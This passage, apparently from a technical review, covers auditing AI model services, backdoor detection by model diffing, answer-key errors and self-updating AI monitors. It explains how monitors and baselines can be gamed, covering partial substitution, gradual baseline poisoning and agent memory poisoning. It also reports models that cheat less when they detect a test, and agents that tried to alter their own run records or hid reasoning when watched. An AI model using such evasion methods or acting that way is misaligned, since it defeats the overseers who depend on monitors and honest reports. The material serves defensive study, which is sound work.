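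Small samples from identical models differ by chance. To set a threshold, the auditor can repeatedly draw two samples from the trusted copy and record the distance between them. If only 5% of these distances exceed the threshold, the false alarm rate is 5%.

The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against quantised models and models with a hidden watermark in their text, using 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test can't show whether such a difference comes from deliberate substitution, compression or a software fault.

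Later audits looked at unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the services with a fingerprinting tool, which guesses a model's identity from its answers to chosen questions. Eleven offerings failed. Some advertised as GPT-5 behaved more like a much smaller open model. *KBF* (2026) reports a lower rate in another sample, where 7 of 28 offerings were inconsistent with their references.

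These failures can create false references for later research. On one test of harmful answers, Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90, while all three resellers' versions scored about 0.67. Anyone who published the lower score as Gemini's would give other researchers a wrong baseline, even if they copied every number correctly.

### Honest variation and partial substitution

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed replies from an original model with replies from its quantised copy. When the copy supplied 20% of the replies, Model Equality Testing flagged the mixture barely more often than it would flag a service that used only the original model. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

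Honest providers also complicate the test because they choose different randomness settings, repetition penalties and hidden instructions, and usually don't document them. An auditor who compares every service with one trusted installation may therefore flag honest providers. Accepting a wider range of settings reduces these false alarms but makes it easier for dishonest providers to pass, much as a larger acceptance radius in face recognition helps impostors.

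*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how well Model Equality Testing detects substitutes when calibrated to tolerate a range of legitimate settings. Given 200 short replies, 10% of them from a substitute, the test detected none of the substitutions. A newer method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which checks where the service's reply ranks among replies from a local copy of the model, also detected none.

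The company's own method first adjusts for changes that affect all the replies, such as a higher randomness setting. It then counts individual replies to which the claimed model would still assign a very low probability. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. But in one setting the substitute was the previous release of the same model, which is the substitution a provider could defend most easily. There the method detected no cases at 10% substitution and only 7% of cases at 25%.

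### Repeating the computation

An auditor with the weights can make a stricter check by recomputing the output. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the fact that a model's random choices come from a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence of random values. At each step, the model gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ. The software adds random noise gᵢ, scaled by a temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total,

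zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

If the provider and the auditor use the same seed, they add the same noise and should pick the same token. Suppose the auditor's totals are 2.3 for "red" and 2.1 for "blue", but the provider returned "blue". Rounding on different hardware could cause a gap of 0.2. If the total for "blue" were −3, the gap would be 5.3, which rounding would be unlikely to cause.

Honest providers' tokens matched the auditor's over 98% of the time. The method separated a model quantised to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly using 300 tokens of output. A provider has much less room to cheat than in a test that only compares overall patterns, but it has to share its seed and sampling method. The auditor also needs the weights, so outsiders can't use the method on closed models.

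The auditor must still decide which software counts as correct. For one model, a popular software library produced deviations about as large as those from compressing the model's working memory. Karvonen and colleagues left the library out of their main reference pool. Including it would have made the test worse at detecting that kind of compression. They let users decide which differences are acceptable.

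Secure hardware could instead attest which software and weights a server has loaded. When Cai and colleagues tested such hardware with a small model handling 64 requests at once, total output fell by less than 3% and the wait for the first token rose by 16%. Users would have to trust the hardware maker and would still need a record of which weights to expect.

Cryptographic proofs can link an answer to particular weights without relying on special hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights. If the weights are public, as in *Sable* (2026), anyone can check that the commitment matches them. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes proofs for closed models, whose weights stay secret. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) explain in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that proofs for closed models link an answer to whatever weights the provider committed to, without checking those weights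 against an outside reference.

### A faithful copy of a flawed model

All these methods test whether a service matches a trusted copy of the model. If the published weights contain a backdoor, a service that runs them faithfully has the same backdoor and passes. Sending the trigger as a test prompt wouldn't help, because the service and the trusted copy would both misbehave, and the distance between them would still be zero.

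Gao and colleagues found that their test usually detected further training, even after a single pass over 1,000 examples. If a provider removed the backdoor by training the model further, the test would probably flag the repaired version and pass the flawed one. A failed test is a reason to investigate, but the fault may be in the reference.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Developers usually adapt a general base model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Comparing the two versions can reveal what the extra training changed. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on ordinary web text and subtract the scores they give each possible next token v,

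Δ(v) = ℓ_tuned(v) − ℓ_base(v)

The method then lists the tokens whose scores most often rise sharply. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking may favour "cake" even in unrelated text. In models with deliberately implanted biases, the lists pointed to more than a third of the biases, even though the method had no information about what to look for.

The subtraction also removes anything the two models share. Suppose a flaw in the base model adds 4 to the score of "whale" in certain contexts, and fine-tuning adds 3 to the score of "cake". Both models have the flaw, so the difference is 3 for "cake" and 0 for "whale". If fine-tuning weakened the flaw from 4 to 1, the difference for "whale" would be −3. A list of the largest increases would still omit "whale", even though part of the flaw remained.

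Other methods compare weights or activations, but they rely on the base model in the same way. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explicitly assumes that an attacker inserted the backdoor by fine-tuning an "originally benign base model". Its best method subtracts one set of weights from the other and translates the main changes into words. In 11 of 12 settings, the method ranked a word that pointed to the backdoor's behaviour among its first ten. The researchers knew which words to look for, but a real auditor would have to recognise them in the list. The researchers also found ways to evade each type of comparison, and they advise auditors to combine several.

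For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one setting, words associated with refusing a request ranked just as high for the control as for the backdoored model. Without the control, this ranking would have looked like a successful detection. The comparison had correctly found that fine-tuning changed how the model refused requests, but that change was not evidence of a backdoor.

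Comparison methods are also becoming easier to use. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) traced fine-tuned behaviours to particular internal features in ten test models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that having a language model describe the differences between two models worked about as well as a more elaborate method. Even better tools can't recover a flaw that both models share, so the condition of the base model matters more as auditors come to rely on these comparisons.

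A base model can pick up a flaw from its training text. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), an outsider can plant behaviours by putting poisoned pages on the web, and earlier experiments found that some planted behaviours survived later training. But in one of the models Souly and colleagues poisoned, between 50 and 100 examples of safety training greatly weakened the backdoor, though they did not remove it completely. Later training may therefore reduce the danger, but an auditor can't assume that it has.

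Using another developer's model as the reference would avoid some shared flaws, but unrelated models differ in so many ways that the effects of fine-tuning would be hard to pick out. The base model needs tests of its own, with prompts and standards that don't come from the model.

### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key can record either a particular model's answers or the correct answers. *KBF* uses the first kind. Its auditors collect questions that the official model answers consistently, then put the same questions to a reseller. A false answer works in this key as long as the official model gives it consistently, whereas a benchmark, a standard test of ability, needs correct answers.

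Benchmark keys contain many unintentional errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, rechecked MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of its questions contained an error, such as a wrong key, an unclear question or more than one correct option. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined.

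These errors in the key matter most when models are good. Suppose 60 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key. A model that answers every question correctly scores 94%. A second model matches the key on 920 of the 940 correctly keyed questions and on 30 of the 60 wrongly keyed ones. It scores 95% and ranks first, although it answers at least 50 questions incorrectly, including the 30 where it matched a wrong key. The same 60 errors would hardly affect a comparison between models scoring 40% and 60%.

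Developers also use answer keys in training. In reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, a model attempts a question several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the key. A common method reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. With this method, a plausible error in the key does more harm than an absurd one. Suppose the right answer is 12 but a typo changed the key to 7,012. If no attempt gives 7,012, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If the key is 24 instead, and the model gives that answer in two of eight attempts, training reinforces those two and discourages the correct ones.

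Training with a wrong answer key can have little effect on the finished model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model from the Qwen family on deliberately incorrect answers. Its score on a standard test rose by about 24 percentage points, compared with about 29 when they used correct answers. The same approach often failed with models from other families. Training probably brought out skills the Qwen model already had, even when the answer key was wrong. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that the key was sound, and one model family's results with a bad key are a poor guide to how others will respond.

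The researchers in that experiment introduced the deliberate errors themselves, and there seems to be no documented case of an attacker secretly changing a major benchmark's answer key. The evidence of deception by model services is stronger but still incomplete, because a fingerprint can suggest that a reseller runs the wrong model without showing whether the reseller knows. Ordinary mistakes are the better-established problem in answer keys, and people have to check the answers to find them.

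### Signing models and keeping records

Even a sound reference needs protection from later changes. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) include the compromise of a model registry, the store from which applications load their models, among the threats operators should monitor. They argue for audit logs that connect each kind of attack to the evidence it would leave.

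*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that publishes hashes of a model's weights. As with the face templates in Windows Hello, an attacker who can replace the hash along with the file can hide the change. A digital signature prevents this if the attacker doesn't have the signing key. The publisher computes

s = Sign(secret key, H(file))

and users check s with the matching public key. They need to get that public key from a source they trust, or an attacker could supply a false key along with a false model. The method works equally well for weights, datasets and answer keys.

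In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a tool for signing models. The tool signs a list of hashes covering all of a model's files, so a user can detect a change to any of them. It can also link the signature to a verified identity and record the signature in a public log. NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue the same year. A signature protects only users whose software checks it and rejects files that fail the check.

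Disclosure among model services has been much weaker. In Gao and colleagues' 2024 audit, only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could alter a model's output. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 unofficial resellers in the 2026 audit. A signature on the original weights doesn't help customers of such a service on its own, because they never receive the file and can't tell whether the server loaded it. They would also need recomputation or secure hardware.

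A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is good. A developer who unknowingly trains a model on poisoned web pages will sign it, and the signature will protect the backdoor from alteration along with the rest of the model. Signing an answer key that contains 60 mistakes will likewise protect the mistakes.

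Provenance records help with some of these problems. They list where a model's data came from, which base model it was built on and who changed it at each stage. If someone finds a flaw in a base model, the records show which fine-tuned versions may have inherited it. Access logs can show who edited an answer key and when, provided the editor can't also alter the log. Neither the records nor the logs would reveal a mistake that was there from the start.

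Errors in an answer key can be caught by having two people solve each question separately and investigating any disagreement. If each makes mistakes on 5% of questions, independently of the other, both will be wrong on 0.25%. Shared misconceptions and ambiguous wording would make the true figure higher. After a correction, the publisher should sign the key as a new version and report which version was used for each score, since the correction can change a model's score even if the model hasn't changed.

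## AI monitors whose baseline keeps learning

Some AI monitors build their reference from the activity they watch and keep revising it, unlike a published model or answer key, which stays the same until somebody changes it. These monitors mostly watch AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. An agent's normal behaviour changes whenever its users, tools or tasks change, so a fixed baseline would soon raise false alarms. A baseline that updates itself avoids this but, like a self-updating face template, can come to include behaviour that the monitor should have flagged.

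### From a log entry to a later decision

According to *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of the field, detectors that use language models to find anomalies in logs tend to divide the log into sessions or time windows, turn each one into a representation such as a vector, and score how unusual it is.

Suppose an agent answers questions from a customer database, and its monitor records how many megabytes of customer data the agent reads in each session. The baseline is the average of 100 sessions, initially 20 megabytes, and the monitor raises an alarm when a session differs from it by more than 10 megabytes. One day the agent reads 30 megabytes. The monitor raises no alarm and adds the session to the baseline in place of a 20-megabyte session, so the average rises to 20.1. The next day a session of 30.1 megabytes passes, although it would have raised an alarm the day before.

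One session barely changes the average, but if 100 sessions in a row arrive at the upper limit, the average reaches 30 megabytes and the monitor accepts sessions of 40 megabytes. An attacker or a growing customer base could cause this, and the log would look the same in both cases.

*TraceAegis* (2025) presents a tool-call detector that learns the usual structure of an agent's sequences of actions and results, then flags new sequences that depart from it. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites an F1 score above 0.94 for this detector but notes that it needs labelled templates for each scenario. Its baseline is therefore closer to fixed, unless an operator regenerates the templates from recent logs. In their paper on threat monitoring, Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring how far a new query lies from past harmless ones. They also list tampering with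 monitoring data and feedback loops from online updates among the threats to AI applications, and either could corrupt the record of past queries.

### Guardrails that look up past judgements

A guardrail checks an agent's action before the agent carries it out. Some guardrails store their judgements and retrieve similar ones when a new case arrives. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI systems that evaluate other AI systems, describes this kind of memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. One question it raises about any such memory is which event authorises an update. In biometrics, the authorising event also distinguishes self-update from updates that need a passcode.

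*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a guardrail that allows an action, allows it with a warning, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review. Fixed rules handle actions that contain a recognisably dangerous pattern. A language model assesses the others, whose danger depends on their purpose. For example, the same command can send routine statistics to a company's server or stolen passwords to an attacker's.

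The guardrail shows similar past cases to the judge, which then makes its own decision. Yang found that reusing the verdict on the most similar past action gave the right answer only about 58% of the time, because harmless and harmful actions often look nearly identical. When the system stored every verdict, the judge's accuracy on these difficult actions rose by only about 2 percentage points, and wrong precedents could reduce accuracy in one category. When it stored a verdict only if two judges agreed, accuracy rose from about 70% to 84%, and the share of stored verdicts that were correct rose from 70% to 97%.

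About 62% of verdicts passed this test. Of 1,000 new verdicts, the system would store about 620, of which about 19 would be wrong. Storing all 1,000 would have included about 300 wrong ones. However, these errors were the judge's own mistakes. Yang assumes that nobody has compromised the guardrail. He tested the learning process by replaying recorded verdicts instead of running it on live traffic. An attacker who can choose how an action looks might find one that both judges misread. The judges would then agree, and the system would store the wrong verdict.

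A wrong precedent can influence every later action that resembles it, however many correct precedents the system holds on other matters. The memory shares this weakness with the nearest-sample face matcher, which two accepted fakes were usually enough to defeat. If a guardrail retrieved the three most similar cases and followed the majority, two wrong precedents among those three would decide the outcome, even if the memory also held 10,000 correct ones.

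Other published guardrails store different information. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), each guard looks up similar cases with their stored labels and confidence scores. A risky or uncertain match makes the guard more cautious, so a false record that labels a similar case safe with high confidence could remove that extra caution. *AGrail* (2025) stores a set of safety checks instead of verdicts and revises the set as it runs. These are research systems, and little public information seems to exist on how many commercial guardrails update themselves this way.

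### Alarms for drift

A drift alarm compares a recent window of activity with an older one and warns the operator if they differ too much. A simple version raises the alarm when

‖m_recent − m_older‖ > T

where the two m's are the averages of the two windows. Suppose T is 0.5 radii, a radius being the distance at which the monitor flags a single session, and the alarm compares each week with the week before. A shift of 0.4 radii a week never triggers it, but after ten weeks the average has moved 4 radii. The limit on runs of face-template updates has the same weakness. Keeping one early window fixed and comparing every new week with it would reveal the total change.

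Such alarms also miss other kinds of change besides slow change. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) showed that data can change in ways that commonly used drift detectors miss. For example, an alarm that compares only averages would not go off if half of an agent's sessions began to read 10 megabytes more and the other half 10 megabytes less.

An attacker may also want the system to react to a change that isn't real. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) distinguishes attacks that use individual bad inputs from those that imitate a whole new pattern of behaviour. Individual bad inputs can slow or exaggerate a system's response to a real change. A false pattern can make the system adapt wrongly or stop it from adapting. The attacker can also inject false data during a real change. For an AI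 monitor, that time might be the week after a model upgrade, when operators expect the baseline to move.

### What the drift bounds imply for AI monitors

If the baseline is a running mean, Kloft and Laskov's ceiling of v/(1 − v) radii applies, where v is the attacker's share of evenly mixed data.

| Attacker's share of the data | Ceiling on displacement, in radii |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.053 |
| 30% | 0.43 |
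| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 100% | none |

Outsiders who supply 5% of the sessions can do little harm to this kind of baseline. In the database example, where the radius is 10 megabytes, they could raise the average from 20 to about 20.5 megabytes. But an attacker can influence a larger share of the data than their share of accounts suggests. If an agent reads the same malicious web page in 30% of its sessions, the attacker influences 30% of the data, even if every session belongs to a different honest user.

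Some monitors watch a single agent that produces the entire log. If an attacker has taken over that agent, or if the model itself has aims its developer didn't intend, all the data comes from the adversary and the ceiling no longer applies. This is an inference from the theory, and no published experiment seems to have tested it on an AI monitor. A compromised agent might not know what its monitor measures, and would then move the baseline more slowly or set off alarms.

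Without a ceiling, the main protection is the number of sessions an attack takes. Agents produce sessions quickly, whereas someone poisoning a phone's biometric reference has to be in front of the phone for every attempt. With a finite window of 1,000 sessions, moving the mean by 2 radii takes 2,000 sessions. With an infinite window that starts with 1,000, it takes at least 6,389. A busy service that runs 5,000 sessions a day would reach either number in less than two days.

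### Poisoned detectors in industrial plants

The closest experiments on gradually poisoning monitors come from industrial control systems, the computers that run plants such as waterworks. Operators often retrain attack detectors on recent sensor readings because a detector trained on old data can become useless as the plant changes.

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) studies an attacker who controls one or more sensors. The attacker might, for example, report a low water level while a tank is full, so that the tank overflows. The detector is an autoencoder that predicts each reading and raises an alarm when the gap between prediction and reading stays above a threshold for a short period. Only readings that raise no alarm go into the next round of training. The attacker therefore changes the readings gradually,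 until the retrained detector accepts the false water level.

The poisoned readings must not raise alarms, and the retrained detector must still accept ordinary readings, or the operators would notice a problem. Kravchik and colleagues developed two ways to choose readings that meet these conditions. Both worked on artificial data and on data from a real industrial system. They assumed the attacker knew the detector's internal parameters and retraining schedule, which they consider realistic because states sponsor many attacks on such systems.

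*Can't Boil This Frog*, published earlier in 2020, was more reassuring. It found that retrained detectors of the same general type resisted poisoning better than systems that classify images or malware. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a detector can resist one attack and fail against a stronger one. The later result matters more for security, but the earlier one suggests that slow poisoning isn't always easy. Random corruption also seems to do less damage than a directed attack. Ozbek and colleagues found that adding random noise to normal training records from a water treatment testbed had far less effect than adding records of real attacks.

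In Kravchik and colleagues' experiment, the plant's controller and the detector received the same false readings, so the detector had no independent measurement of the tank. The researchers note that spare sensors protect against faults but not against an attacker who can reach all of them. An AI monitor has the same problem if the agent can edit its own log. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI found that its agents had tried to alter records of their own runs. The outside evaluator METR found no evidence that any had succeeded in tampering with their recorded reasoning. A monitor that learns from logs needs a separate system to write them, and the agent must not have permission to change that system.

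### Poisoned memories in AI agents

Many agents have a long-term memory that stores notes from one session for use in another. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) breaks an attack on this memory into three steps: harmful information enters the memory, the agent retrieves it during a later request, and it changes what the agent does. A false precedent in a guardrail would have to go through the same steps, so experiments on agent memory are useful evidence about guardrails, although success rates may differ.

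An early attack on agent memory, which used only ordinary queries, reportedly planted its notes in over 95% of attempts and achieved its goal in over 70% on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that these figures come largely from idealised conditions. It also reports that existing defences, including a filter for harmful text, failed against the attack because each planted note contained plausible reasoning and looked harmless by itself.

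*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that poisoned memories pushed their responses towards the attacker's goal in 55% to 67% of cases. The same agents completed 91% to 97% of their tasks correctly without poisoning, so being good at ordinary tasks gave them little protection. Cleaning the stored memories reduced the attack's success rate to 27%, while accuracy on unpoisoned tasks stayed at 93%. The defence was much less effective against harder attacks, as the attack's success rate rose from 8% at the first of three difficulty levels to 37% at the third.

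Notes that entered memory through other agents or tool results did more damage than notes from users. Guardrails often have to read tool results to judge whether an action is safe, so they can't easily block this route. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) also focuses on this route, and says that earlier work had not tested it on current agents or measured how much defending against it would reduce usefulness.

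According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents do better at long tasks when they write to memory and retrieve from it freely, but this also gives attackers more opportunities. Existing defences against malicious instructions in an agent's input cover only some of these attacks. A stricter rule for storing notes would presumably also keep out useful ones, as a strict update threshold does in biometrics.

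### Baselines recorded during tests

A new agent has no history of real use, so a builder may record its first baseline during tests, a step that corresponds to biometric enrolment. This works only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as it will later, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor agents are weakening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the results for a general audience. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. 凤凰网 also reported this result.

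A model can consider that it may be in a test without letting this affect what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic used. It counts only cases in which a model internally treats the situation as a test and this affects a substantial choice. Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

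A small experiment gives some idea of the effect's possible size. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the effect was measured on only one task, chosen because models cheated on it.

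Suppose an agent cheated at a rate of 7% in tests and 34% in real use. A monitor whose baseline came from the tests would raise alarms as soon as real work began. The alarms would be correct, but an operator might blame them on an unrealistic baseline and let the monitor relearn from live data. After enough updates, the monitor would treat 34% as normal and stop raising alarms, whereas a fixed baseline would have kept the difference visible.

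None of this shows that a model has deliberately poisoned a baseline. A model may behave more carefully in a test because tests resemble situations in which its training rewarded care, without any plan to mislead a monitor later. Models also misjudge whether their environment is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examined an incident during AISI's own testing and found that the model wrongly described its targets as simulated when the evidence available to it didn't justify that. The investigation also cites an OpenAI figure that models in the company's internal deployment traffic showed awareness of being in a simulation 0.76% of the time. That is far below AISI's 96%, but the figures cover different models and use different measures.

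*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work that altered a model's internal activations to make it behave in tests more as it would in real use. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Recording the baseline during closely supervised real work would avoid part of this problem, but a model that notices the supervision may change its behaviour in response. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

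### Which biometric defences carry over

Of the main biometric defences, outside confirmation of updates transfers best to AI monitors, and it is the only one that researchers have built into AI guardrails and tested in some form. The judge in *Workerville* (2026), a study of agent safety, retrieves the three most similar past cases from a collection labelled by human annotators. *LiSA* (2026) describes a guardrail that adapts from a small number of its own mistakes, each with a corrected label. In both designs, a wrong verdict can't become a precedent merely because the guardrail produced it.

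The confirmation has to come from a source the attacker can't influence. *Membrane* (2026) has a model create, revise or delete memory entries after each decision, based partly on a verdict about whether the guardrail was right. In the experiment this verdict was reliable because the researchers already knew which queries were harmful. A deployed guardrail would need another source for the verdict. If it relied on user complaints, an attacker could report a correct refusal as a mistake. A second AI judge, as in Yang's system, costs less than a person but reads the same text as the first and may make the same errors. Based on Yang's figures, one compromise would be for people to review only the 38% of verdicts that the judges don't agree on, plus a random sample of the rest to look for shared mistakes.

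In *SafeCoEvo* (2026), a guardrail and an agent's memory adapt together. Its instructions require the lessons stored in memory to be based on evidence such as official feedback and actual tool results, and forbid lessons that would teach the agent to get around a safety mechanism. These rules are sensible, but they depend on a language model following them when it writes the lessons, so they are weaker than a passcode.

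A frozen copy of the original baseline would restore a ceiling even when the attacker supplies all the data. Suppose the monitor compares each session with a blend of the original mean m₀ and the adaptive mean m,

b = w·m₀ + (1 − w)·m

where w is the weight of the original. An attacker who always submits inputs at the edge of the region around b can move b by at most (1 − w)/w radii. With w = 0.8, the limit is 0.25 radii, so the average in the database example could never exceed 22.5 megabytes. The drawback is that the blend follows only a fifth of any genuine change, and someone has to renew the original when the agent's work changes substantially. There seem to be no published tests of this defence on AI monitors.

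Renewing a baseline could be easier for an AI system than for a person. An operator can save old tasks and rerun the same version of the model on them, but nobody can rescan a person's face as it was last year. If the model hasn't changed but its behaviour on the old tasks has, the cause must lie elsewhere, for example in its memory, its tools or the randomness of its answers. The comparison is much less useful if the model detects that the repeated tasks are a test.

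Limiting the share of data from any one source is well supported by theory and by Kloft and Laskov's test on web traffic, but again it has apparently not been tested on AI monitors. It suits a public service with many independent users, if attackers can't easily open thousands of accounts. It doesn't help when one agent produces the whole log. Adding logs from other copies of the same model wouldn't solve this. A flaw in the model's weights would affect every copy, so all the copies would count as one source.

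Checks on the direction of updates are the least certain to transfer. A new tool or a model upgrade can shift all of an agent's sessions the same way at once, which would look like poisoning. But operators know when they installed an upgrade, and can treat a steady shift at any other time as more suspicious. If a guardrail stores its judgements, operators could also count how many revisions make it stricter and how many make it more lenient. If both were equally likely, 35 or more of 50 revisions would make it more lenient only about 0.3% of the time. The count would be misleading just after the launch of an overly strict guardrail, when most honest corrections would also make it more lenient. Researchers don't seem to have tried either check on an AI monitor.
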